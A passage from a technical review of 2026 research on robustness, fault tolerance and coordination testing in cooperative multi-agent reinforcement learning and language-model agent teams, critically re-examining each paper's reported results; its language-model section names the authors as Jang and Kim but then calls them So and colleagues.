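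This comes close to testing whether longer training damaged the Palisades firefighting coordinator. It does not settle the question, because picking the best of many versions raises the score even if robustness only fluctuates at random. Plotting the average robustness of all the teams against training time would show whether robustness really declines. Early stopping also requires someone to know in advance which disturbances to test.

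Several other settings affected all three scores:

- **Critic's learning rate.** In these algorithms one network, the actor, chooses actions, and another, the critic, estimates future reward. Teams did better when the critic learned faster than the actor, so that the actor could rely on up-to-date estimates.
- **Activation function.** A common unit in neural networks, ReLU, outputs zero for every negative input, and some units stay at zero throughout training. A disturbance can switch them on and introduce errors, much as the unused scenario label may have misled the Palisades coordinator. A variant called Leaky ReLU, which lets a small signal through, did better.
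- **GAE and PopArt.** GAE smooths the estimate of how much better an action was than expected, and PopArt rescales the critic's targets. Both are standard, but both lowered the scores on average.
- **Parameter sharing.** Giving all agents the same network speeds up learning, but it also lowered the average scores. Agents with different jobs need different behaviour, and a weakness in a shared network affects the whole team.
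- **Exploration.** MAPPO and HAPPO teams gained from trying more varied actions in training.

A later analysis of the best combination of settings for each task complicates this advice. It estimates how far each setting's individual effect carries over into the combined gain, and a positive weight means that it does.

| Setting | Average effect on its own | Weight in combination |
|---|---|---|
| PopArt off | Helps | 2.05 |
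| Parameter sharing on | Hurts | 0.89 |
| Faster critic | Helps | 0.78 |
| Leaky ReLU | Helps | −0.24 |
| GAE off | Helps | −0.57 |

Parameter sharing has a positive weight because it helped in the traffic tasks, where the agents are alike. Leaky ReLU and switching off GAE look less dependable than the paper's summary suggests. The right choice also depends on the task. When Li and colleagues switched off GAE for a simulated running robot whose joints are separate agents, the return fell from 19,273 to 6,629.

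With the best settings for each task, cooperation rose by 52.60% on average, robustness by 34.78% and resilience by 60.34%. These figures are probably optimistic, because the researchers chose the settings using the same scores they reported. In a fairer check, they applied the chosen settings to ERNIE, a training method designed for robustness, and the three scores rose by 89.43%, 65.83% and 82.96%. This check used settings from other teams, but the tasks and disturbances were the same. The large rise in cooperation also shows that the default teams were far from optimal, so much of the gain in robustness may reflect greater competence.

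### A trainer that chooses when teammates fail

*Learning Robust Multi-Agent Policies via Selective Adversarial Fault Induction* (Mguni, Sun and colleagues, 2026) proposes MARTA, a training method that deliberately makes agents fail so that the team learns what to do when a member malfunctions. Teams do not learn this from better settings. Many earlier methods train against an adversary that interferes at every step. Mguni and colleagues argue that this makes teams too cautious, because they defend against failures that hardly matter. In the combat simulations, teams trained with constantly perturbed actions also did worse than teams trained with plain MAPPO.

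MARTA adds two players to a team of N agents, which makes a game of N + 2 players. At each step:

1. The agents choose their intended actions.
2. The Adversary proposes a faulty action for each agent, which can be random or as harmful as possible.
3. The Switcher picks a number from 0 to N. If it picks 0, every agent acts as intended. If it picks i, the Adversary's action replaces that of agent i.
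4. The team receives its reward, and all the players learn from the result.

The agents try to maximise the team's return, and the Adversary tries to minimise it. The Switcher also wants a low return but pays a cost c for every malfunction:

Switcher's score = −E[Σ γᵗ(rₜ + c·Iₜ)]

Here Iₜ is 1 if an agent malfunctions at step t and 0 otherwise. Suppose a faulty car lowers the expected return by 1 on an open road and by 10 at a junction. With c = 3, the Switcher causes faults only at the junction. With c close to 0, it causes them in both places, as a constant adversary would, and with c above 10 it causes none. Designers who find it hard to choose c can instead give the Switcher a fixed budget of malfunctions.

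In Traffic Junction, a task where cars must cross without colliding, the trained Switcher mostly caused faults at junctions, entrances and exits. Mguni and colleagues prove that the game has a single solution and that learning converges to it, if the players store their values in tables or linear functions. They acknowledge that the proof does not cover the deep networks in their experiments.

The table gives final returns in tests with malfunctions, averaged over three training runs. The VDN method adds up the agents' values. In Level-Based Foraging, agents must combine their strength to collect food, and in SimpleTag they chase a target.

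| Task | QMIX | QMIX with MARTA | VDN | VDN with MARTA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic Junction | −54.2 | −48.2 | −40.1 | −24.9 |
| Level-Based Foraging | 0.65 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.97 |
| SimpleTag | 395 | 480 | 347 | 420 |
| StarCraft, three marines | 1.14 | 2.45 | 2.57 | 5.57 |
| StarCraft, eight marines | 4.18 | 4.57 | 5.08 | 5.58 |
| StarCraft, mixed team of five | 4.87 | 6.08 | 6.05 | 7.31 |

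QMIX and VDN often faced different faults, so the only fair comparisons are between each method with and without MARTA. Teams with MARTA did better in all 12 comparisons, which is more convincing than any single result. The largest gains, 115% and 117% with three marines, started from very low scores. The three VDN runs on that map had a mean score of 2.57 and a standard deviation of 3.14. In Li and colleagues' tests, a MAPPO team without faults scored 18.62 on a map with the same name. The two set-ups may score battles differently, but even with MARTA, the three-marine teams probably lost most of their battles.

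Choosing when faults occur contributed to the gains, since the team did much worse in SimpleTag when Mguni and colleagues replaced the Switcher with a random trigger. They also compared MARTA with EIR, the method that Li and colleagues had found vulnerable to wrong observations. The two methods did about equally well when the same agent failed with the same probability in training and testing, but MARTA did better in all four tasks when any agent could fail at any moment in testing. This agrees with the finding that protection against one pattern of errors does not extend to another, since MARTA teams train with faults that move from agent to agent.

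The test faults were mostly brief. At each step, an agent lost control with a probability of between 0.1 and 0.6, and it could recover at the next. These experiments do not test whether a team can reassign the role of an agent it has lost for good, such as a crashed scout. Mguni and colleagues, who presented MARTA at ICML 2026, stress that the Switcher and the Adversary are removed after training, so the deployed team runs as fast as before. That team also has no component for detecting a fault or telling other agents about one, so each agent has to respond to whatever it can see.

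### Training against a set of possible environments

A team can also prepare for changes in its surroundings without training under the changed conditions. In *Distributionally Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Robust Value Factorization*, Qu, Yeh and colleagues (2026) train a team in one environment but value each action as if the environment might be somewhat worse. The uncertainty radius, ρ, sets how much worse on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 is ordinary training.

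Suppose, for illustration, that an action leads with equal probability to a state worth 10 or a state worth 4, and that the worst possible state is worth 0. The expected value is 7. With ρ = 0.1, the two versions of the method give different answers:

- **Contamination:** with probability 0.1, anything can happen, so the team assumes the worst. The value is 0.9 × 7 + 0.1 × 0 = 6.3.
- **Total variation:** an imagined opponent can move up to 0.1 of the probability from any outcome to any other. It takes it from the best outcome, and the value is 0.4 × 10 + 0.5 × 4 + 0.1 × 0 = 6.

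Extending this to a team is not straightforward, because agents that each guard against their own worst case can fail to coordinate. In an example by Qu and colleagues, two agents each choose 1 or 2 without knowing which of two environments they are in. The table gives the team's value.

| Joint choice | Environment A | Environment B | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 1 and 2 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
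| 2 and 1 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 2 and 2 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

The team is safest when both agents choose action 1 or both choose action 2. Within each environment, the team's value is exactly the sum of a part for each agent. But if each agent judges an action by the lower of its values in the two environments, agent 1 chooses 2 and agent 2 chooses 1, which guarantees only 0.6. The agents undervalue the safe choices because they add up worst cases from different environments, which cannot both occur at once. When both choose 1, for example, their worst cases add up to 0.5, but agent 1's comes from environment A and agent 2's from environment B.

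The remedy is to derive all the agents' values from one environment, the one worst for the team as a whole. Qu and colleagues' theorem assumes that a single environment contains the worst outcome of every joint choice, but their own example has no such environment. With values from environment A, the agents choose 2 and 1, and with values from B they choose 1 and 2. In the appendix, Qu and colleagues reach the safe choices only by taking one agent's values from A and the other's from B, the kind of mixing the method is meant to prevent. Adding a third environment, in which the joint choices are worth 0.7, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.7, would make the example fit the theorem.

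In practice, the team never has to find the worst environment, because the radius goes directly into the learning target. If the worst possible state is worth 0, the contamination target is

r + γ(1 − ρ) · (value of the next joint choice)

An ordinary team with a lower discount factor, γ(1 − ρ), would have exactly the same target, so a larger radius ρ shortens how far ahead the team looks. This is commonly measured as 1/(1 − γ) steps. In the building task below, which has 288 five-minute steps, Qu and colleagues set γ to about 0.997 so that the team looks a full day ahead. A radius of 0.01 shortens this to about six hours, and a radius of 0.1 to less than 50 minutes.

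### Buildings in other climates and seasons

In the building task, agents control heating and cooling in several zones, with weather from San Diego, Tucson or New York. Qu and colleagues trained teams in one environment and tested them in others. They compared their method with ordinary training and with GroupDR, an older robust method that trains on several environments and optimises for the worst of them. QTRAN is a third way of factorising values, with fewer restrictions than VDN and QMIX. The table gives average normalised returns over five training runs.

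| Test and training method | VDN | QMIX | QTRAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| New season: ordinary | 0.877 | 0.895 | 0.816 |
| New season: GroupDR | 0.624 | 0.499 | 0.508 |
| New season: total variation | 0.898 | 0.916 | 0.861 |
| New season: contamination | 0.869 | 0.911 | 0.825 |
| New season and climate: ordinary | 0.440 | 0.478 | 0.654 |
| New season and climate: GroupDR | 0.624 | 0.383 | 0.520 |
| New season and climate: total variation | 0.627 | 0.520 | 0.733 |
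| New season and climate: contamination | 0.551 | 0.500 | 0.682 |

The total-variation version beat ordinary training in every column, but most of the gains were small compared with the variation between runs. The clearest gain came when both season and climate changed, where VDN rose from 0.440 to 0.627, but GroupDR did just as well there. QTRAN with ordinary training scored higher than either, at 0.654, so the choice of factorisation mattered about as much as robust training.

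Training on more scenarios does not guarantee better results in new conditions. GroupDR trained on several environments, but in a new season it scored far below teams that had trained on only one. The firefighting coordinator that trained on both maps was optimised for average performance, whereas GroupDR is optimised for the worst case. Variety in training may therefore help less if the team optimises only for its hardest scenario.

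In the StarCraft test, three stalkers fought five zealots while large random sensor errors distorted where each stalker saw the enemy. Small values of ρ raised the win rate of both VDN and QMIX teams well above that of ordinary teams. As ρ increased, the improvement grew and then shrank. Qu and colleagues conclude that a moderate radius prepares the team for the change and a large one makes it too conservative. Since this test used the contamination version, a shorter planning horizon also explains this pattern. A shorter horizon can make learning steadier, but if it is too short, the team doesn't plan far enough ahead to win. Li and colleagues also found that lower discount factors, combined with other settings, helped in tasks with short episodes.

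### Does robustness have to cost performance?

Qu and colleagues found that in several cases their robust teams did better than ordinary ones even in the training environment, although engineers often assume that robustness reduces performance in normal conditions. They suggest that robust training corrects errors that arise because agents see only part of the situation and decide separately.

By definition, no robust policy can outscore an optimal one in the training conditions. If robust training raises the score there, ordinary training had stopped short of the optimum, as it clearly had for the default teams in Li and colleagues' study. While a team is still below the optimum, it can become more robust without scoring lower in the training conditions, and can even score higher.

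Preparing for faults should reduce performance in normal conditions when the ordinary team is already close to the best score. For example, the two robots that planned for a broken radio lost two percentage points from a success rate of 0.99. Results from the StarCraft teams with a large radius and the GroupDR teams in a new season suggest that the loss also grows with the amount of trouble the team prepares for. MARTA's returns all come from tests with faults, so they do not show how its training affects performance when nothing breaks. They do show slower learning in Traffic Junction, where the QMIX team with MARTA finished ahead but had a 42% worse average return over the whole of training.

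For these reasons, a comparison in training conditions should include a well-tuned ordinary team. If the ordinary team is poorly tuned, almost any improvement to training will seem to add robustness without reducing performance in those conditions.

### Unfamiliar teammates without a model of them

A competent new teammate can still cause trouble if its habits are different. Some methods have each agent infer what kind of partner it has. LeRoy and Kolb (2025), in *IPPO Learns the Game, Not the Team*, instead tried varying the partners during training.

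Rotation Policy Training is applied to a team of two drones that chase moving targets and two observers that spot targets the drones cannot see. It keeps three policies for each of the four agents, each learned with a different algorithm, and picks one at random for each agent at the start of every episode. MARTA varies the team in a similar way, but it uses malfunctioning agents instead of working agents with unfamiliar policies.

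The main comparison was with independent PPO, in which each agent learns from its own observations and rewards and keeps the same partners throughout. For the test, LeRoy and Kolb replaced one policy in each episode with one they had trained separately, using an algorithm not used in the rotation. The table gives mean rewards and standard deviations.

| Training | Usual teammates | One unfamiliar teammate |
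|---|---|---|
| Independent PPO | 125.06 ± 141.62 | 129.38 ± 153.70 |
| Rotating partners | 153.38 ± 157.39 | 174.52 ± 180.29 |
| One network per type of agent | −4.20 ± 24.71 | 6.00 ± 35.93 |

The rotating team scored higher, but the difference was not statistically significant, and the team needed nine million training steps instead of three million. LeRoy and Kolb conclude that independent PPO already copes with new partners. They argue that each agent's partners keep changing as they learn, so the agent cannot develop habits that suit only one of them. That cannot be the whole explanation, because robots that learn to swerve together also adapt to changing partners, but they still develop conventions that fail with partners they did not train with.

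A non-significant difference is also weak evidence that two methods are equally good. With rewards this variable, an 80% chance of detecting a 45-point gap would require roughly 220 test episodes per method. Even that many episodes would not measure variation between training runs.

The team that shared networks barely learned the task, so its score with a new teammate means little. But its failure is evidence against the advice to share parameters among similar agents, because the drones shared one network and the observers shared another.

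Neither of the other two teams lost any reward when an unfamiliar teammate joined. They may have learned general coordination, or the task may need few conventions. Replacing an observer with one that moves at random would help distinguish these explanations, because drones that hardly depend on their observers would score about the same.

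## Tests of whether a team is coordinating at all

A team's score does not show whether its members coordinate well or hardly depend on one another, and the difference matters once a new mission requires them to work together. Checking each agent separately does not help either. Imani and Lan (2026) point out in *AI-Against-AI Conflict in Distributed Tactical Autonomy* that every agent can act sensibly on its own observations while the team fails. If two drones disagree slightly about who is responsible for a task, they may duplicate work, leave an area uncovered or fly too close together. Imani and Lan therefore want assurance to cover "coordination invariants", conditions that must hold across the team throughout a mission.

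Their paper, from an AAAI symposium, is about drones facing an intelligent adversary and reports no experiments. Its argument also holds without an adversary. In the example of two robots and a changed payoff, each robot responded correctly to what it knew, but the team still lost 20 when only one switched. The argument does not include a way to measure coordination.

### Benchmarks that agents can solve without memory

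In *Probing Dec-POMDP Reasoning in Cooperative MARL*, Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues (2026) examined whether common benchmarks require coordination under partial information. They used 37 scenarios, including the speaker and listener, SMAX combat, the cooking game Overcooked and the card game Hanabi. In most scenarios, they trained teams with MAPPO and with independent PPO, with and without memory, ten times each. Agents without memory react only to what they currently see.

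One diagnostic is the difference in return between teams with and without memory. The other five use mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another.

| Measure | Does knowing this | help predict the agent's action | beyond this? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observation–action relevance | its current view | yes or no | – |
| History–action relevance | its past | yes or no | its current view |
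| Private information flow | a teammate's past and current view | yes or no | its own past and current view |
| Action coupling | a teammate's action in the same step | yes or no | both agents' current views |
| Directed action information | a teammate's past | yes or no | its own past |

To tell real dependence from noise, Tessera and colleagues shuffled each agent's actions within each episode and recalculated the measures. They counted a property as present if any agent's value, under any training method, exceeded the average for the shuffled data.

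Memory brought a significant advantage in only 16 of the 37 scenarios. Private information flow appeared in 26, action coupling in 24 and directed action information in 30. The measures respond to task design. For example, the second version of Overcooked hides information from some players, and private information flow appeared in 9 of its 11 layouts, compared with 1 of 5 in the original.

The figure of 16 depends heavily on which scenarios are in the sample. Memory helped on all 12 SMAX maps and in none of the 16 Overcooked layouts. In five of those layouts every agent sees the whole kitchen, so memory adds little. A task may still need memory even when adding it gives no advantage. Memory made no significant difference in Hanabi, a standard test of acting on hidden information, and Tessera and colleagues attribute this to the algorithms' failure to use memory.

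Small values of the other measures are hard to trust. An agent without memory cannot use its past, so its true history–action relevance is zero. Yet on a map with five marines against six, independent PPO agents without memory scored 0.03, while MAPPO agents with memory scored 0.09. The test for presence is also lenient, because one agent under one training method is enough to pass it. The counts of 26, 24 and 30 are therefore probably too high.

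When the mission changes, the most useful distinction is between agents that respond to their teammates and agents that follow a fixed arrangement. All five original Overcooked layouts showed action coupling, but only two showed directed action information. Tessera and colleagues read this as a sign of rigid conventions about who stands where. They suggest that such teams may tolerate noisy sensors, because they hardly use their sensors, but fail when the task or a teammate changes. If so, the disturbance tests and a test with a new mission could rank the same teams in opposite orders.

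They tested only the claim about noise. Noise reduced performance more in Simple Spread, where agents must cover separate landmarks, than in a task where actions depended less on current observations. This is weak support, because the two tasks also differ in other ways. Rearranging the kitchens after training would show whether the measures predict which teams fail. Until someone does this, the measures are better for choosing benchmarks than for forecasting failure. If agents without memory do as well in a scenario as agents with it, a high score there is no evidence that a team could handle a mission that requires memory.

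### Equal returns from different teamwork

Counting events is simpler than estimating information. *Coordination Matters* (Cardei, Landers and Doryab, 2026) measures four aspects of teamwork: interference, joint completion of tasks, division of labour and efficiency. Its main test is a simulation called STAT, in which agents choose tasks on a map, travel to them and carry them out. If several agents choose the same task, the nearest one keeps it and the others stand idle for one step.

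The table compares two kinds of team, each with five agents and 100 tasks. One learned with MAA2C, a method related to MAPPO, and the other with independent Q-learning (IQL), in which each agent learns its own value estimates. The figures are averages over five training runs.

| Aspect | Measure | MAA2C | IQL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Return | 6,090 | 6,106 |
| Interference | Tasks chosen by more than one agent, per decision point | 0.016 | 0.101 |
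| Joint completion | Tasks completed per step | 0.198 | 0.203 |
| Division of labour | Distinct tasks assigned, per agent | 0.040 | 0.041 |
| Efficiency | Agents forced to stand idle, per decision point | 0.017 | 0.154 |

The returns differed by 0.3%, but the IQL agents stood idle after conflicts about nine times as often. Such pairs are common. In 121 of 276 comparisons between methods, the two teams' returns were within 1% of each other, and in 38 of those 121, one team had at least twice as much forced idleness as the other.

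The division-of-labour measure adds almost nothing here. Each completed task is assigned once, so its value is close to the number of tasks completed per step divided by the number of agents. The same is true of the other STAT results.

The conflicts barely affect the return because they waste so few turns. At least one agent gets a task at every decision point, so a mission with 100 tasks has at most 100 such points. The IQL team therefore loses no more than about 15 turns to conflicts, out of roughly 2,500. The same habit could lower the return substantially on a mission where many agents choose at once. With 25 tasks on the same map, MAA2C's lead in return over IQL was 2% for teams of five and 6% for teams of nine. This is only suggestive, because Cardei and colleagues trained new teams for each size instead of transferring the old ones.

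They also retrained three kinds of team with a penalty for every agent that lost a conflict. Conflicts fell by 4% to 22%, while the return on the original task changed by less than 0.4%. This is an example of the tie argument, because the task reward barely favoured policies with fewer conflicts.

A similar contrast appeared among two-agent teams in Level-Based Foraging. MAPPO teams had a return of 0.984 and IQL teams 0.994, but 53% of the MAPPO teams' attempts to lift food failed, compared with 19% for IQL. A new mission might penalise each failed attempt, perhaps because it damages a gripper. If the policies and everything else stay the same, an engineer can calculate each team's new score from the number of failures already recorded. Process measures are most useful for this kind of mission shift, where an event that testers have already counted is penalised more heavily. They are much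 less useful for predicting the effects of changes that make the agents behave differently.

A low interference count can also mean that a team is doing very little. In a simulated warehouse with four robots, MAPPO teams had only 0.16% of their forward moves blocked, compared with 2.27% for independent PPO teams. But the MAPPO teams made only 0.12 deliveries per episode, compared with 2.71 for independent PPO, so an invariant that limited only interference would favour the less productive teams.

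### Looking for starts where agents disagree

Process measures describe the episodes that testers happen to run. *Testing for Coordination Failures in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Gross, Betten and Spieker, 2026) presents DisQ (short for "disagreeing Q-values"), a method meant to select the episodes most likely to fail. It uses each agent's own estimate of the return the team can still earn. Because the agents share a reward, their estimates should in principle be similar.

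Let Qᵢ be the value that agent i gives to its best action, based on what it observes in state s. The DisQ score adds up the differences between all pairs of agents:

D(s) = Σ |Qᵢ − Qⱼ|, over all pairs i < j

If one agent expects a return of 100 and another expects 20, D(s) is 80. With a third agent that expects 90, it is 80 + 10 + 70 = 160. The procedure is as follows:

1. Run 25 ordinary episodes and record D at the start of each.
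2. Set the threshold λ at the 90th percentile of these scores.
3. Generate a new starting state, at random or with a genetic algorithm, which combines and alters starts that produced low returns.
4. Calculate D(s) from the agents' networks, without running the simulation.
5. Run the episode only if D(s) > λ. Otherwise, generate another start.

An episode counts as a failure if its return is in roughly the lowest 5% of that team's returns under random testing. Gross and colleagues tested "centralised" teams, whose agents share one network, and "decentralised" teams, whose agents each have their own. The table gives the percentage of failed episodes for four of the 16 settings.

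| Setting | Random | Random with DisQ | Genetic | Genetic with DisQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speaker and listener, decentralised | 5.0 | 11.4 | 10.8 | 22.7 |
| Simple Spread, two agents, decentralised | 5.0 | 8.5 | 15.0 | 20.3 |
| Simple Spread, three agents, centralised | 5.0 | 3.4 | 20.7 | 5.9 |
| Knight Wizard Zombies, centralised | 5.2 | 4.6 | 5.7 | 5.2 |

DisQ can greatly reduce the simulation needed to find failures. With the decentralised speaker and listener, genetic testing with DisQ found 1,008 failures in 4,444 episodes, while random testing needed 25,000 episodes to find 1,250. Adding DisQ raised the failure rate of random testing in 12 of the 16 settings, but it improved genetic testing in only eight. DisQ also needs well-trained teams. With partly trained centralised teams, random testing with DisQ often found fewer failures than random testing alone.

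The best result comes from a team that was probably not coordinating. The decentralised listener ended up nearest to a wrong landmark in 99.2% of failed episodes and 64.4% of the others, or about 66% of all episodes. The standard version of this task has three landmarks, so a listener that ignored the speaker and guessed would be wrong about 67% of the time. The failures are therefore probably guesses that happened to leave the listener far from its goal, rather than lapses in working communication.

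In this task the two agents also have good reason to disagree, because only the listener sees how far away the landmarks are. An unusual layout can therefore produce a large D(s) even if neither agent makes a mistake. Gross and colleagues warn that their definition of failure does not distinguish poor coordination from poor play by one agent.

In Knight Wizard Zombies, a game where a knight and a wizard hold off zombies, DisQ fails partly because the agents' starting positions account for only 0.4% of the variation in reward. The researchers ran 5,000 random episodes per setting and checked D at every step. The table sorts the failed episodes by when D first exceeded λ.

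| Setting | At the start | Only later | Never |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight Wizard Zombies, centralised | 10.7% | 3.8% | 85.4% |
| Knight Wizard Zombies, decentralised | 6.0% | 31.2% | 62.8% |
| Simple Spread, two agents, centralised | 16.3% | 9.9% | 73.8% |
| Simple Spread, two agents, decentralised | 22.3% | 59.5% | 18.2% |

About 10% of all episodes exceed λ at the start by design, so 10.7% is no better than chance. In decentralised Simple Spread, watching D throughout the episode would catch 81.8% of failures instead of 22.3%, but it would also flag 37.6% of successful episodes. Since failures are rare, only about one in eight flagged episodes would fail. Watching D would not help with centralised teams, because D exceeded λ about as often in successful episodes as in failed ones.

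DisQ misses errors that agents share, and agents trained on the same original task are likely to make the same mistakes after a mission shift. In one of the paper's examples, two agents estimated returns of around −40, differing by only 4.5, but the actual return was −83. If only the reward changes, the stored estimates and D(s) stay the same, however badly the team now scores. Unfamiliar surroundings might cause the agents' estimates to diverge, which would make DisQ a low-compute way to decide which held-out scenarios to run first, but the experiments did not test this.

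The method also doesn't work for many of the learned teams in earlier sections. MAPPO's standard critic gives every agent the same estimate, so D is always zero. Under value factorisation, each agent's part of the team value is not a forecast of the team's return, so a difference between two agents' parts does not necessarily mean that they disagree.

### Language-model teams outside their own domain

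Poor coordination can be even harder to detect in teams of language models, because one capable model may solve the problem alone. *Superficial Success vs. Internal Breakdown* (Jang and Kim, 2026) studied methods that design such teams automatically. Each agent is a copy of the same model, GPT-oss-20B, with its own role description. The team's topology consists of these roles and the connections that determine which agents read whose messages. AFlow builds the topology step by step, while AgentDropout starts with many connections and removes those that seem unnecessary.

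So and colleagues designed teams for six domains, using at most 100 example questions, then tested every team unchanged in all six. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for AgentDropout, averaged over three runs.

| Test domain | Team designed for that domain | Legal team | Commonsense team | Team designed on all six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal | 63.5 | 63.5 | 0.6 | 60.2 |
| Detective | 47.9 | 44.2 | 0.5 | 46.7 |
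| Several documents | 58.4 | 57.4 | 41.5 | 52.9 |
| Science | 38.9 | 41.8 | 0.1 | 41.1 |
| Mathematics | 63.8 | 65.5 | 15.7 | 64.4 |
| Commonsense | 72.5 | 70.0 | 72.5 | 75.3 |

So and colleagues call the failure to transfer "topological overfitting". In the most extreme case, the commonsense team, which was designed on true-or-false questions, kept answering "True" to multiple-choice questions. Much of this failure may come from the answer format rather than from how the agents work together.

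The legal team transferred much better than the paper suggests. So and colleagues report that its accuracy fell from 63.5% on legal questions to an average of 55.8% in five other domains, but the tests differ in difficulty. Teams designed for those five domains averaged 56.3% on them, so the legal team was only about half a point behind. As with the firefighting fleet, a cross-scenario table is easier to interpret when it includes a specialist's score for each scenario.

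One team designed on a mixture of all six domains, with the same number of examples, worked almost as well as six specialists. However, this remedy was not reliable. In repeat AgentDropout tests with a version of Qwen3, the mixed team scored 70.0% on legal questions but only 5.6% on science questions and 12.7% on commonsense questions.

The paper's other finding is "illusory coordination", in which a team answers correctly although its agents do not work together as intended. To detect it, So and colleagues compare texts by how similar their meanings are. An agent's role alignment is

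R = (similarity of its output to its role) × (1 − average similarity to its teammates' outputs)

For instance, an agent with similarities of 0.5 and 0.6 scores 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. A second measure, connection significance, weights each incoming message by how closely the agent's output resembles it. The weight is positive if a judge model rates the message as useful and negative otherwise.

When the legal team moved to science questions, it answered slightly more of them correctly than the science team did, but its role alignment fell to 22% of its value on legal questions and its connection significance became strongly negative. In one example, an agent assigned to extract legal text attempted a physics calculation. A judge model also sorted 100 records of team runs by type of failure, and 59.1% of the failures involved roles or connections.

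The drop in role alignment is hard to interpret because an answer about physics will seldom resemble a description of legal work, even if the agent does its part well. High scores for role alignment and connection significance also do not guarantee that a team can handle a new domain. The commonsense team scored higher on both measures on legal questions than on its own domain, yet it answered only 0.6% of the legal questions correctly. Across individual questions, both measures had almost no correlation with accuracy.

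Swapping parts of the team gives clearer evidence. When So and colleagues replaced a team's roles with those from other domains but kept its connections, accuracy fell by 13.0 points on average. Replacing the connections and keeping the roles lowered it by only 1.2 points. The exception was questions that required facts from several documents, where new connections lowered accuracy by 5.4 points.

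For most of these domains, changing which agents can contact each other should matter little, while a change that makes their roles unsuitable could hurt performance. The exchange does not show whether the agents needed to communicate, because they sent each other messages in both versions. Removing the messages, or giving one agent the whole question, would test that directly. Running the same comparison on a new mission would show whether the team still gained anything from working together.
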